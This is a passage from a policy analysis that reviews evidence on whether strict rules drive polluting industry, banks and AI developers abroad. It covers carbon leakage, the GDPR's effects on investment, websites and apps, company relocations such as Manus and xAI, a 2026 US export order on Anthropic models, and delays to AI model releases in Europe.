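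The studies also differ in whether they look at rules in the host country or in the investor's home country. Chiappini and Gerard ask whether strict rules keep investors out of a country, and Bialek and Weichenrieder ask the same about German firms. In the Drexel paper, strictness in the host country made little difference overall, but strictness at home was followed by more purchases of companies abroad. That second result is significant only at the 10% level, meaning that chance alone would produce one as strong about one time in ten.

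Evidence of relocation is stronger in the cases where theory predicts it. When rich countries tightened their rules by 10%, their firms in dirty industries made 15.9% more acquisitions in poorer countries and started 7.5% more new projects there. For the United States, that would be about six more acquisitions and five more new projects a year. Carril-Caccia and colleagues report 72 estimates broken down by industry, type of investment and countries' incomes, so about seven would pass a 10% significance test by chance. The acquisitions figure is unlikely to be one of these, because it also passes a 1% test.

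An effect of this size can be hard to detect in the total number of projects. If dirty projects going from rich to poorer countries make up 5% of all projects, a 16% increase in them raises the total by only 0.8%. Findings of no overall effect and of a large effect in some industries can therefore both be correct.

Many laws include "grandfathering", which lets existing plants follow softer rules than new ones. A company that buys an old factory abroad can keep following those softer rules, and if the country is strict, it can also get a lower price to make up for future compliance costs. This explains why German firms might still buy plants in countries where they would not build them. It may also explain why firms under pressure at home turn to acquisitions, which are faster than building.

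South Asia has laxer pollution rules than the rich countries it trades with, and exports from some of its polluting industries have grown, so it is easily mistaken for a pollution haven. When Saleem and Gozgor tested this industry by industry, the link between lax rules and exports weakened. Changes in demand, supply chains and what the region is good at making explained at least as much as pollution rules did.

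Chiappini and Gerard found that investment responded more to a government's written climate policy than to its enforcement. They measured written policy by counting climate laws and international agreements, and enforcement by comparing each country's emissions with the level expected from its mix of industries. They suggest that investors treat a new law as a sign of future costs, whereas enforcement is hard to observe in advance.

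Chiappini and Gerard's measure of enforcement is crude, though. It divides the economy into only four broad sectors, and a country with plenty of hydroelectric power would score well even if it enforced nothing. This may partly explain the weak response to enforcement. They also accept that they may have found a correlation rather than a cause, since firms could be reacting to rules across a whole region.

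### Carbon emissions

Carbon dioxide is the best-studied case of harm that crosses borders, and most of the evidence comes from two policies. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty, set binding limits on the emissions of many rich countries but not on those of developing ones. The EU's emissions trading system, which began in 2005, requires power stations and heavy industry to hold an allowance for each tonne they emit. They can trade these allowances, which puts a price on emissions.

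Before and during these policies, economists used computer models of world trade to forecast leakage. Branger and Quirion (2014) reviewed 25 such studies in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?* Without a border charge on carbon, most of the forecast leakage rates were between 5% and 25%, with an average of 14%.

Later studies mostly found no leakage from the European system. *Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies* (Dechezleprêtre et al., 2022) used data on where 1,122 multinationals produced their emissions from 2007 to 2014. The European system covered 261 of them. These companies already had sites outside Europe and could have shifted production easily, but the study found no sign that they moved emissions out of Europe, even to countries with lax climate policies. *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European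 Manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) examined trade flows instead and also found no evidence of leakage.

The results for the Kyoto Protocol are different. Aichele and Felbermayr (2015), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, estimated the carbon emitted in making traded goods. Countries with binding emissions limits ended up importing about 8% more of this carbon from countries without them.

This 8% differs from a leakage rate, which divides the added carbon in imports by the cut in the country's own emissions. Suppose a country's imports from countries without limits contain 20 units of carbon, so that Kyoto adds 1.6. If the treaty also cut the country's own emissions by 8 units, the leakage rate is 0.2. If it cut them by only 2, the rate is 0.8. The result is also harder to interpret because China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, around when many rich countries were ratifying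 the treaty. Chinese exports would have grown rapidly without Kyoto, and no statistical method can remove all of that growth with certainty.

One reason the forecasts predicted leakage that the European studies didn't detect is that the real policy was less strict than many of the simulated ones. Manufacturers received most of their allowances free, and for much of 2012 to 2017 an allowance cost less than €10. A plant that closed also stopped receiving free allowances, which gave its owner a reason to keep it open. The European findings are therefore weak evidence about the effects of an expensive rule.

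The simulations also include leakage through lower world fuel prices. Lower prices affect regulated and unregulated companies alike, so comparing the two groups won't reveal this leakage.

In heavy industry, production may also shift abroad without any plant relocating. A steelworks is too expensive to move, but its owner can delay repairs, cut output or cancel an expansion while imports fill the gap. Saleem and Gozgor expect leakage in steel and cement to take these forms. Such a slow decline would be easy to miss in a study covering less than ten years.

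The United States provides a test in the opposite direction, because it has regulated local air pollution strictly but greenhouse gases lightly. If climate rules elsewhere drove industry out, some of it should have moved there. *Globalization and Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, breaks down changes in emissions from American manufacturing since 1990 and finds no evidence that emissions moved into or out of the country.

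Under the higher forecasts, climate policy would still cut global emissions, since a leakage rate of 25% offsets only a quarter of the reduction at home.

### Banks

Banking is a closer match than heavy goods like batteries and steel for the parts of AI that are only software, because a bank can move money abroad instantly.

Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, compared lending between pairs of countries with how strictly each country regulated its banks. They found strong evidence that banks had transferred funds to markets with fewer regulations. The link was much stronger when the receiving country was developed and protected property and lenders' rights. Banks wanted lighter rules but also wanted their loans repaid, so countries with few rules and unreliable courts attracted much less lending.

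In *"When the Cat's Away the Mice Will Play"*, Ongena, Popov and Udell (2013) studied lending by 155 banks to 9,613 firms in 16 countries. Banks whose home countries placed tighter restrictions on their activities had lower lending standards abroad. Higher minimum capital requirements at home, which make a bank rely more on its owners' money and less on borrowing, were also associated with lower standards abroad, but less strongly. The pattern was stronger where home supervisors were less effective, and the host country's rules did not explain it.

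The banks in that study could obey strict rules at home and take their risks through their foreign operations without moving their headquarters, so a count of banks leaving the country would not have included this risk-taking.

Banks from countries with strict rules tended to make riskier loans abroad, but so did banks from countries where it was easy to open a new bank. Competition and regulation can both reduce a bank's profits at home, and either could lead it to look for riskier business elsewhere. The study also can't fully rule out that banks from countries with strict rules differed from other banks in unmeasured ways.

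### Which findings apply to AI

AI models are cheap to transport, like recycled metal, but expensive to build plants for, like cement. A company can send a trained model across a border as a file, but it can't send the data centre that produced it. When Ederington and colleagues tested their three obstacles together, the cost of buildings was the only one that still clearly reduced an industry's response to rules. On that evidence, a rule on training would do little to move the very largest projects, at least at first. Work that needs less hardware, such as modifying an existing model, would move more easily. Saleem and Gozgor list technology companies among the businesses most able to relocate, which is truer of this lighter work than of frontier training.

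Developers that already have data centres in several countries are in a similar position to the manufacturers that Curtis and colleagues studied. They can keep their sites and expand the ones under lighter rules. Among American factories, this shift took up to twenty years to show fully. It could happen sooner in AI, because companies buy new hardware far more quickly than factories replace their buildings, but a year or two without visible movement would still be weak evidence that developers won't shift.

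Firms' responses also depend on how large compliance costs are relative to total costs. If a developer spends $500 million training a model, a $5 million safety test adds 1%. American manufacturers' spending on pollution control was roughly the same share of their spending on materials, and most industries barely responded to costs of that size. But these studies cover rules that make an activity more expensive, so we can't infer from them how firms would react to a ban on training models above a certain size.

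If investors respond more to written laws than to enforcement, an AI law could affect where companies build before regulators enforce it. A government that passes a strict law and then fails to enforce it might lose investment without getting safer systems. The banking evidence suggests a partial remedy, since banks took less risk abroad where their home supervisors were effective. An AI regulator might likewise do better if it can see what its companies do in other countries.

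Little of this evidence applies to rules on sales, such as most of those in the AI Act, because pollution limits and banking rules depend mainly on where a firm produces or who supervises it.

The battery study could trace harm because it covered dozens of plants and thousands of births. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and one dangerous project in a country with lax rules could matter more than a hundred ordinary ones. Statistical averages are of limited use with so few cases, so evidence about AI has to come mostly from what individual companies have done.

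## Have AI firms, investment or training moved because of rules?

A company can move its headquarters without moving any engineers, and its staff don't have to relocate for it to train a model on another continent. To judge whether a rule caused a move, we need to know what moved, which rule was involved, and whether tax, investors or a chip shortage would explain it just as well.

### California's two safety bills

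In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a much tougher bill than SB 53. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that broke these rules and caused serious harm.

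Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, that it could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, so leaving would not avoid it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, dismissed talk of moving headquarters as theatre for the same reason. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so Kwon's prediction was never tested.

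California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The leading developers have published safety frameworks, and none is known to have left the state because of the law.

One frontier developer, xAI, ended up with a headquarters outside California in February 2026, when it became part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which is based in Texas. California's new AI law, SB 53, had taken effect a month earlier, but Musk had announced SpaceX's departure from the state in 2024, and he blamed a law about schools and pupils' gender identity. A count of frontier developers that left California after SB 53 would include xAI, even though the AI law did not cause the move.

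OpenAI's decision to stay in California is also hard to interpret. In October 2025, weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, the company needed the attorney general's agreement to change its corporate structure, and he obtained a commitment that it would remain in the state. OpenAI therefore had a reason to stay unrelated to how burdensome it found the new law.

This record doesn't show that the warnings about SB 1047 were wrong, because SB 53 requires much less. It doesn't require annual audits or a way to shut a model down. It also applies to companies based outside California, so moving to Texas probably wouldn't have avoided it. Both sides should therefore have expected developers to stay. A costly rule that applied only to work done inside the state would be a fairer test.

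### Manus and Langdock

The Chinese start-up Butterfly Effect released Manus in March 2025. Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research or building a website with little supervision. The following month the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company. The US Treasury then enquired about the deal under rules that took effect in January 2025 and restrict American investment in Chinese AI.

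That summer the company moved its headquarters and about 40 of its core technical staff to Singapore, and laid off many of the others in China. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it for a reported $2 billion or more. China's commerce ministry opened a review of the sale in January 2026, and in April the state planning agency prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it.

Manus moved people as well as paperwork, unlike many companies said to have relocated, and rules very probably contributed to the move. The most important of these rules seem to have been American. Manus needed American investors, and it ran partly on Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in China. Its customers were mostly outside China, so it had commercial reasons to leave even without the investment rules. None of these reasons involved avoiding a safety test, and Manus built its agent on other companies'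 models instead of training a frontier model itself.

China's reaction matters more for the wider argument. Woodruff argued that Washington could stop a frontier developer from leaving the United States. Beijing let Manus leave but claimed authority over its sale months later, which suggests that a country can claim jurisdiction over a company that started there even after the company has left. Other Chinese founders now have reason to doubt that an office in Singapore will put them beyond Beijing's reach. They may stay in China or start their next company abroad.

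In 2026 a smaller company, the German start-up Langdock, moved its legal headquarters from the United States to Germany, where AI rules are stricter. Langdock gives businesses access to AI models. Euronews' *Why this fast-growing German AI start-up is moving its parent company* (2026) calls the move highly unusual and says it cost millions. Start-ups often set up an American parent company because American investors prefer one.

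Langdock wants to become a "European hyperscaler", a very large cloud computing company, and a German parent may help it win customers who worry about depending on the United States. The AI Act gave it little reason to move into or out of Europe, since the Act applies to sales there wherever the seller is based. The case shows that some companies will pay to come under European law, though Langdock mainly moved a legal entity.

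### The American export order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to immediately stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

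The government cited national security without giving details. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials seemed worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company said the technique exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It added that new releases would more or less stop if the government applied the same standard to every developer.

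The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). It had let a small group of approved organisations resume using Mythos 5 the week before.

European officials first tried to regain access. The European Commission said that the controls "should not be discriminatory" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The EU's cybersecurity agency had lost access along with everyone else, and *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (The Next Web, 2026) describes how the Commission negotiated with the White House about a private company's product.

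Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, wrote to the EU's technology commissioner proposing that they explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". He offered legal certainty, access to the European market, and capital. But he did not explain how the move would work, and he admitted that people would doubt it was possible, according to The Express Tribune's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026). The letter appeared two days before the controls ended. Stanciuc (2026), in *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*, says that the models were switched off only outside the United States, but Anthropic's statement says that all its customers lost access.

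Anthropic did not move. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reported that the Commission said on 1 July it would "intensify" its talks with the company, but these were about letting the cybersecurity agency use Mythos. Two weeks later, members of the European Parliament questioned Donny Greenberg, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, about American control over the company's models. He said Anthropic would keep working with the US government towards a more predictable framework, according to White, in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*.

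*Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms* (Stanciuc, October 2026) describes plans for a joint venture between Anthropic and the private equity firm Hg, with hubs in London and Berlin. Anthropic would be expanding into Europe, and its headquarters would stay where they are.

The dispute ended too soon to show whether severe restrictions drive developers out. The government had stopped Anthropic from selling its best products, and within weeks a European minister offered to host it, but no company could have planned a move in that time. Moving also wouldn't have solved the problem, because the order barred foreigners from using the models. Giving them to Austrian staff at a new laboratory in Vienna would have broken it.

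The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* calls Austria's proposal unrealistic, partly because the Trump administration would probably retaliate. Toma (2026), in *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, adds that Anthropic would still have depended on the United States for chips and cloud services after moving. American companies supply about 70% of Europe's cloud market. Toma is a business consultant writing an opinion piece, but Woodruff makes much the same point.

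Customers can switch suppliers much faster than a laboratory can move. The Decoder describes AI investor Xiaoyin Qu's scenario in which European companies run Chinese models on their own computers instead of relying on OpenAI and Anthropic. If a safety order takes one developer's model off the market and its users switch to a model with weaker safeguards, the risky activity has moved abroad even though no company has relocated. There is no sign that this happened on a large scale in 18 days, but repeated or longer bans would make it more likely.

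### Training in another country

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese technology companies have reportedly responded by training some of their models in Southeast Asian data centres equipped with chips they cannot buy at home. A company sends its training data abroad, rents the computers and brings the finished model back. Its headquarters and most of its researchers stay in China.

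Chinese companies training AI models in Southeast Asia are the best example so far of a rule changing where developers train. The American controls mainly restrict where chips may be shipped, and a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia doesn't import any. Some of these companies also have customers in Southeast Asia and would have used data centres there anyway, but that alone doesn't explain why they would train models there for use in China.

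The example shows that training can move, but not that a safety rule would move it. In the earlier comparison, a developer leaves when the cost of complying (C) is higher than the cost of moving (F). C is very high for a Chinese developer, because complying means training on slower or scarcer chips and perhaps falling behind its rivals. F is low, because the company rents computers in a data centre that somebody else has built. A safety test that adds 1% to the cost of training gives a developer far less reason to move. Chinese AI rules also still apply to these companies when they release the model in China.

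A British court case shows that training a model abroad can help a developer avoid a copyright claim, whatever its reasons for training there. In 2023 the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, accusing it of copying millions of photographs to train the model. British copyright law applies to copying that takes place in the UK, and Stability said it had trained the model elsewhere. Getty had no evidence to the contrary, so it dropped this part of its case during the trial in June 2025.

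Getty then relied on a different argument, that the trained model was itself an illegal copy which Stability had brought into the UK. The High Court rejected this in November 2025 because it found that the model did not store copies of the photographs, though the judge accepted that the law on importing illegal copies could apply to something intangible, like software. Getty won only a narrow point about trade marks, because some early versions of the model had produced images with Getty's watermark. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal the importing ruling.

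Stability therefore never had to defend its training under British law, even though its head office is in London. This doesn't show that copyright law drove the training out of Britain, because Stability rented computers from Amazon, and a start-up that needed thousands of advanced chips would probably have gone to an American cloud company anyway. So a rule on training may not apply to a local company, even if the company never intended to avoid it.

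### American investment after the GDPR

Investment is easier to track than training because databases record thousands of deals. The most useful study, by the economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin, Mario Leccese and Liad Wagman, examined whether the GDPR made American venture capitalists less willing to back European start-ups. It used data on 97,717 investments made between 2014 and 2019 in 24 EU countries and the United States. *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, summarises their working paper.

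The economists compared investment in European and American start-ups before and after the GDPR began to apply in May 2018. If investors everywhere had become more cautious that year, investment in both groups would have fallen. They also compared American investors with European ones, who should have found the new law easier to understand.

After May 2018, the monthly number of European deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to American deals, and the amount invested fell by 13%. Deals led by European investors did not fall significantly. Europe lost an estimated $1.6 billion of American investment a year. The number of deals fell more than the amount invested, which suggests that the missing deals were smaller than average.

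The fall was sharpest for start-ups that work with data, as we would expect if the GDPR was responsible. Start-ups raising money for the first time also lost more than those that had raised it before. Other changes at around the same time could also have reduced investment. For example, an American tax reform took effect in January 2018 and may have made investing at home more attractive, but a general tax change wouldn't obviously affect data start-ups more than others.

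Some American investors stayed in Europe but let others lead the deals. The share of European deals with both American and European investors rose by 37 percentage points, mainly because Americans joined as junior partners. This gave them a local partner who knew the rules and shared the risk. The 21% figure therefore overstates how far American investors withdrew, because they still took part in some of the deals they stopped leading. The fall also became smaller as investors adapted.

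Two of the four economists, Jia and Wagman, acknowledge support from the Data Catalyst Institute, a group that works on technology policy. That is a good reason for other researchers to try to repeat the result, though not a reason to reject it.

The estimated loss from the GDPR, $1.6 billion a year, is about 2% of the extra venture capital the EU would have needed to match the American rate of investment. Venture capital investment averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the United States. The EU's economy was worth roughly $16 trillion in 2018, so matching the American rate would have taken about $80 billion more a year. In the terms economists use for pollution, this is a haven effect, because a strict rule moved some money at the margin. It doesn't give much support to the haven hypothesis, because the rule wasn't the main reason Europe had so much less venture capital.

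The GDPR also covers American companies that serve Europeans, so an investor doesn't escape it by choosing a start-up in Texas. But a young European company usually finds its first customers at home and has to comply from the start, while an American one can grow for years before it sells to Europe. This may be why the GDPR affected where investors put their money.

### Studies that find little effect

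Tomić and Dragičević (2026) also arrive at a figure of about 2%, but for something different, in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a London School of Economics discussion paper. They ask why the EU spends a smaller share of its GDP on research and development than the United States. They use data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023 to estimate how much of the gap each of six factors explains.

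| Factor | Share of the gap explained | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmented capital markets | 51% | 42.6% to 59.4% |
| Mix of industries | 48% | 39.5% to 56.5% |
| Public spending on research | 34% | 26.1% to 41.9% |
| Supply of venture capital | 12% | 5.8% to 18.2% |
| Market integration | 8% | 2.1% to 13.9% |
| Strictness of regulation | 1.7% | −4.0% to 9.7% |

The shares add up to about 155% because the factors overlap, so the 1.7% isn't a share of 100%. If the GDPR discouraged American investors, as Jia and colleagues found, much of the damage would appear in this table under venture capital, because the regulation row includes only the effect that remains when the other five factors are held constant.

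A bigger problem for questions about AI is that the paper measures regulation with an OECD index of product market regulation, which covers general barriers to competition such as licensing requirements and state ownership of companies. A country could pass the world's strictest AI law and barely change its score. The result is good evidence against blaming European regulation in general for low research spending, and it is consistent with Bradford's explanation, but it provides very little evidence about rules on frontier models.

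Tomić and Dragičević also look for changes around the dates of particular laws. Research spending rose in the EU after the GDPR took effect, from an average of 1.98% of GDP in 2015–17 to 2.19% in 2019–22. It rose faster in the United States, from 2.78% to 3.41%, but the gap had been widening since 2005 and didn't widen any faster after the GDPR.

For the AI Act, they compare patent applications in 2021, the year the Commission proposed it, with the average for 2016–20. Applications for core AI technology grew by 98% in the EU and by 79% in the United States. This comparison can't show how developers responded to the law, because the Act was still a draft in 2021 and many of that year's inventions must have come from research that began before it was proposed.

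Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, used six years of data on medical devices that use AI to compare approvals, patent filings and venture capital before and after the Act's announcement. They found no lasting, statistically significant change except in OECD data, where averages differed between EU and non-EU countries. The number of approved devices in the EU did not change significantly.

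This counts against the claim that the mere prospect of the AI Act would drive medical AI out of Europe. But makers of medical devices already had to meet strict European safety rules, so the Act adds less to their costs than to those of a company that has never needed approval. A study of an announcement also can't measure the cost of duties that don't yet apply.

### Whether staff have moved

There is very little evidence on whether AI rules cause researchers and engineers to move abroad. The Manus staff who went to Singapore are the clearest case, and they moved with their employer. Stanford HAI's figures on the falling net inflow of researchers to the United States don't show whether AI rules contributed.

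Tomić and Dragičević use patents to test the common claim that strict rules are causing a European brain drain. Each patent application lists where its inventors live and which organisation applied. When a patent had inventors in several countries, they credited part of it to each country. In 2022, about 77 AI patents had European inventors and American applicants, while about 98 had American inventors and European applicants. Tomić and Dragičević conclude that, on balance, talent flows towards Europe.

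These figures compare the country where a patent's inventor lives with the country of its applicant, so they don't track people moving. If an engineer leaves Munich to join Google in California, her next patent will have an American inventor and an American applicant, and she will drop out of the comparison. An American who works for Siemens in Boston counts as a flow towards Europe, even if he has never left the city. Europe's advantage on this measure also fell, from about 47 patents in 2018 to 22 in 2022. To measure a brain drain, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and see whether more of them left after a new rule.

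The American export order could have affected staff more directly than any of the laws discussed here. Foreign employees at Anthropic lost access to models their own company had built. The order lasted eighteen days, which was too short to show whether any of them would leave. If it had lasted a year, some might have moved to jobs in other countries, and the United States would have lost researchers because of a rule meant to keep its technology at home.

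### Firms and projects that never start

The number of companies that publicly leave a country is a poor measure of the effect of its rules. Journalists report office closures, but there is no record to count when a founder decides to start a company in another country or not to start one at all.

In a hypothetical country, founders normally start 100 AI companies a year. After a strict new law, they start only 80 a year, and two existing companies leave each year. Over five years, 10 companies leave and 100 are never started, so a list of departures includes only 10 of the 110 companies the country has lost.

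We would also need to know what happened to the missing companies. Here are two possible outcomes over the same five years:

| | Most founders give up | Most founders go abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that left | 10 | 10 |
| Missing companies that started abroad | 30 | 90 |
| Missing companies that never started anywhere | 70 | 10 |
| Leakage rate | 0.36 | 0.91 |

Both cases look the same from inside the country, with 10 departures and 100 missing companies. If each company is equally risky wherever it operates, the law reduces the world's risky activity by 70 companies' worth in one case and 10 in the other. Telling the two cases apart would require finding the missing founders or comparing the growth in new companies abroad with what it would have been without the law.

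Large companies can also cancel projects without anyone noticing. In August 2024, during the fight over SB 1047, OpenAI reportedly paused talks about more office space in San Francisco because it was unsure about California's rules. It later leased more space in the city, but if it had dropped the plan, no list of relocations would have included it. Such a list would also omit a data centre that a company considered building in one country but built in another.

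Showing that a law has a large hidden effect requires a comparison with similar places or firms that the law didn't affect. Without one, anyone can claim that the law has prevented hundreds of companies from forming, and a lack of visible departures will never disprove it. Jia and colleagues made such a comparison for venture capital. They found that start-ups raising money for the first time suffered most, which suggests that the hidden effect matters, but they put the total loss at a small fraction of the gap between Europe and the United States.

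Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, based his new company, AMI Labs, in Paris, and in March 2026 it announced that it had raised about $1 billion. One well-known founder with ties to France can't represent everyone who chose somewhere else, but his choice is hard to reconcile with the claim that the AI Act makes ambitious AI research impossible in Europe.

Missing firms are probably a bigger problem for estimates about small developers than for those about frontier developers. Training a frontier model takes so much money and so many chips that investors, suppliers and rivals would usually know about a serious attempt to start a new laboratory. It is much easier, though, for a laboratory to hide where its next large training run will take place.

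## Do firms sell one version everywhere, make local versions or withhold?

Companies have to decide what to sell in each country, whether or not a rule makes them move. The longest record of such decisions comes from the GDPR, which has applied to websites and apps around the world since May 2018. It covers organisations based in the EU, and organisations elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor what they do there. It doesn't cover websites whose owners and audiences are both outside the EU, so if those websites also changed in 2018, the GDPR probably had an effect beyond its legal reach.

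### Tracking on 110,000 websites

When a web page loads, it usually contacts other companies' servers to show adverts, count visitors or play videos. Those companies can then collect data about the visitor. Many store a cookie, a small file that identifies the visitor's device. In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) recorded these contacts on 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018. They grouped the sites by location and audience, then estimated how much each group reduced these contacts when the GDPR took effect.

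| Where the site and its audience are | Does the GDPR apply? | Change in outside domains contacted | Change in those that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site in the EU, audience in the EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| Site in the EU, audience elsewhere | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Site elsewhere, audience in the EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Site elsewhere, audience elsewhere | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The last row supports the view that strict rules spread. Sites outside the law made smaller cuts, but they were about 62% of the sample. The study's averages imply that these sites dropped about five cookie-setting contacts for every ten that regulated sites dropped, a leakage rate of roughly −0.5.

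The effect abroad faded within five months. By October 2018, the unregulated sites were contacting about as many cookie-setting domains as just before the GDPR, while the regulated sites stayed near their new, lower level. The leakage rate had therefore returned to about zero.

It is also unclear why the unregulated sites changed. Running one version may have been cheaper than running two. But nobody knew exactly where the law applied in 2018, and a site owner in Canada with a few European readers may have removed trackers as a precaution. Peukert and colleagues had no group of websites that the law could not have influenced, so their estimates depend on the timing of the drop. They checked one rival explanation, the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook data, which broke two months before the GDPR took effect. Contacts with Facebook's servers fell much more after the GDPR took effect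 than after the scandal.

### What companies promised Americans and Europeans

In spring 2018 Google and Facebook announced new privacy policies for users everywhere, and many commentators took this as proof of a Brussels effect. *Cost-Based California Effects* (Frankenreiter, 2022) tested whether other companies did the same. It scored the privacy policies of 150 American websites in April and October 2018 against nine GDPR requirements, such as the right to have personal data erased.

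By October, 52 of the 150 sites met more than half of the requirements for European users, but only 10 did so for American users, and 58 gave Europeans better terms than Americans. Amazon rewrote the policy on its European sites and left the American one unchanged. Pinterest changed the text for everyone but gave some of the new rights only to Europeans. Facebook made an exception to its global promise by leaving facial recognition off unless Europeans turned it on, while it was already on for many Americans. These differences support the view that rules lead firms to treat markets differently.

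Among the 70 sites that had strengthened their policies, Frankenreiter found that those with more visitors were more likely to give Americans the same rights as Europeans. The share of visitors from the EU made no clear difference. The result for site size is the opposite of what the earlier comparison between the cost of separate versions (D) and the cost of selling the compliant one abroad (V) implies. Only V grows much with a firm's foreign sales, so the largest firms should be the most likely to split their products.

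The cost of running two versions can't explain all of the spread. Dating and adult sites were especially likely to give everyone the same rights, presumably because their customers care a lot about privacy. V may be negative for these sites. Frankenreiter suggests that the largest companies may have wanted to discourage American regulators from acting.

Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024), in *Filling the Void*, seem to contradict this. They found that 75% of the firms in their sample used the same privacy policy on their American and European websites, and they attribute this to the cost of meeting different standards in different parts of one firm. Part of the disagreement comes from what each study measured. For example, Pinterest used one policy for everyone, but that policy gave Europeans more rights.

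But the two law professors also found GDPR-style protections in the terms that firms offered Americans, more often when a protection was cheap to provide. The best predictor of whether a firm offered them was whether it had a physical presence in the EU. In NYU Law's *Catching Spills*, an interview about the study of 177 firms, Marotta-Wurgler suggests that European staff may convince their American colleagues that the law matters. If so, rules also spread through staff, which the cost comparison leaves out.

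In *The Impact of User Location on Cookie Notices*, van Eijk, Asghari and colleagues (2021) visited 1,500 European, American and Canadian websites from 18 countries to see what changed. Whether a site showed a cookie notice depended largely on its domain, such as .de or .ca, and not on where the visitor was. The exception was .com sites, which showed different notices inside and outside the EU. These are probably a better guide to what international companies do, because a small German shop has mostly German visitors and little reason to make a second version.

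A crawl of 525 globally popular sites found that users in EU countries encountered 50.5% fewer connections to trackers than users elsewhere, according to Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it*. On these sites, at least, companies evidently find it worthwhile to treat Europeans separately.

### Apps that disappeared

Some developers may have preferred to give up a product altogether. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to exit and reduced new app launches by 47.2%. In the paper's survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built.

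This seems to strongly support the view that firms withhold products, and it goes further than that view predicts. A developer that finds European rules too costly could block European users and keep selling elsewhere, but these apps left the store completely. If the GDPR was the cause, it reduced data collection in countries that never adopted it, which counts as negative leakage, but it also deprived people there of apps that some of them wanted.

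But the departures probably had another cause. Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns, in a reply published by the University of Oxford (2022), point out that Google was removing old and low-quality apps at the same time. It had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet a newer technical standard. The number of apps began to fall in late March 2018, two months before the GDPR took effect, with a drop of 116,654 in a single day. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, had no comparable fall. Europe also provided less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue, so it seems unlikely that a third of the world's apps would leave because of a European law.

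Google's clean-up can't fully explain the fall in new apps, because Janßen and colleagues show that arrivals also roughly halved on Apple's store, from about 200,000 a quarter. A maturing market might explain it, and the study has no unaffected group of apps for comparison because the GDPR applies to developers everywhere. The study gives reasonable evidence that the law discouraged some new products, but only weak evidence that it drove existing ones out.

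### Delays to 375 AI models

The research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI) has made the most complete count of what AI developers do. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026, and compares each one's US release date with its dates in the EU and Britain.

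| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Releases delayed or withheld, Meta | about 26% | about 15% |
| Longest wait for the highest-ranked model of the time | 71 days | none |

About nine in ten releases therefore reached Europeans as soon as they reached Americans. The 71-day wait was for the web app of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in 2024. European developers could use the model from the first day through its API, which lets other software call the model.

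Meta delayed or withheld models in the EU more often than any of the other three companies, so the overall rate overstates how often a typical developer does so. If Meta made a fifth of the releases, for example, the other three delayed or withheld only about 7% of theirs.

Models that handle images, audio or live video also seem to have faced greater barriers than text-only models.

Delays have become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in either market. They did limit some models, such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber, to selected organisations. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns, which led to the export order against Anthropic, may now be a bigger obstacle for Europeans than European regulation.

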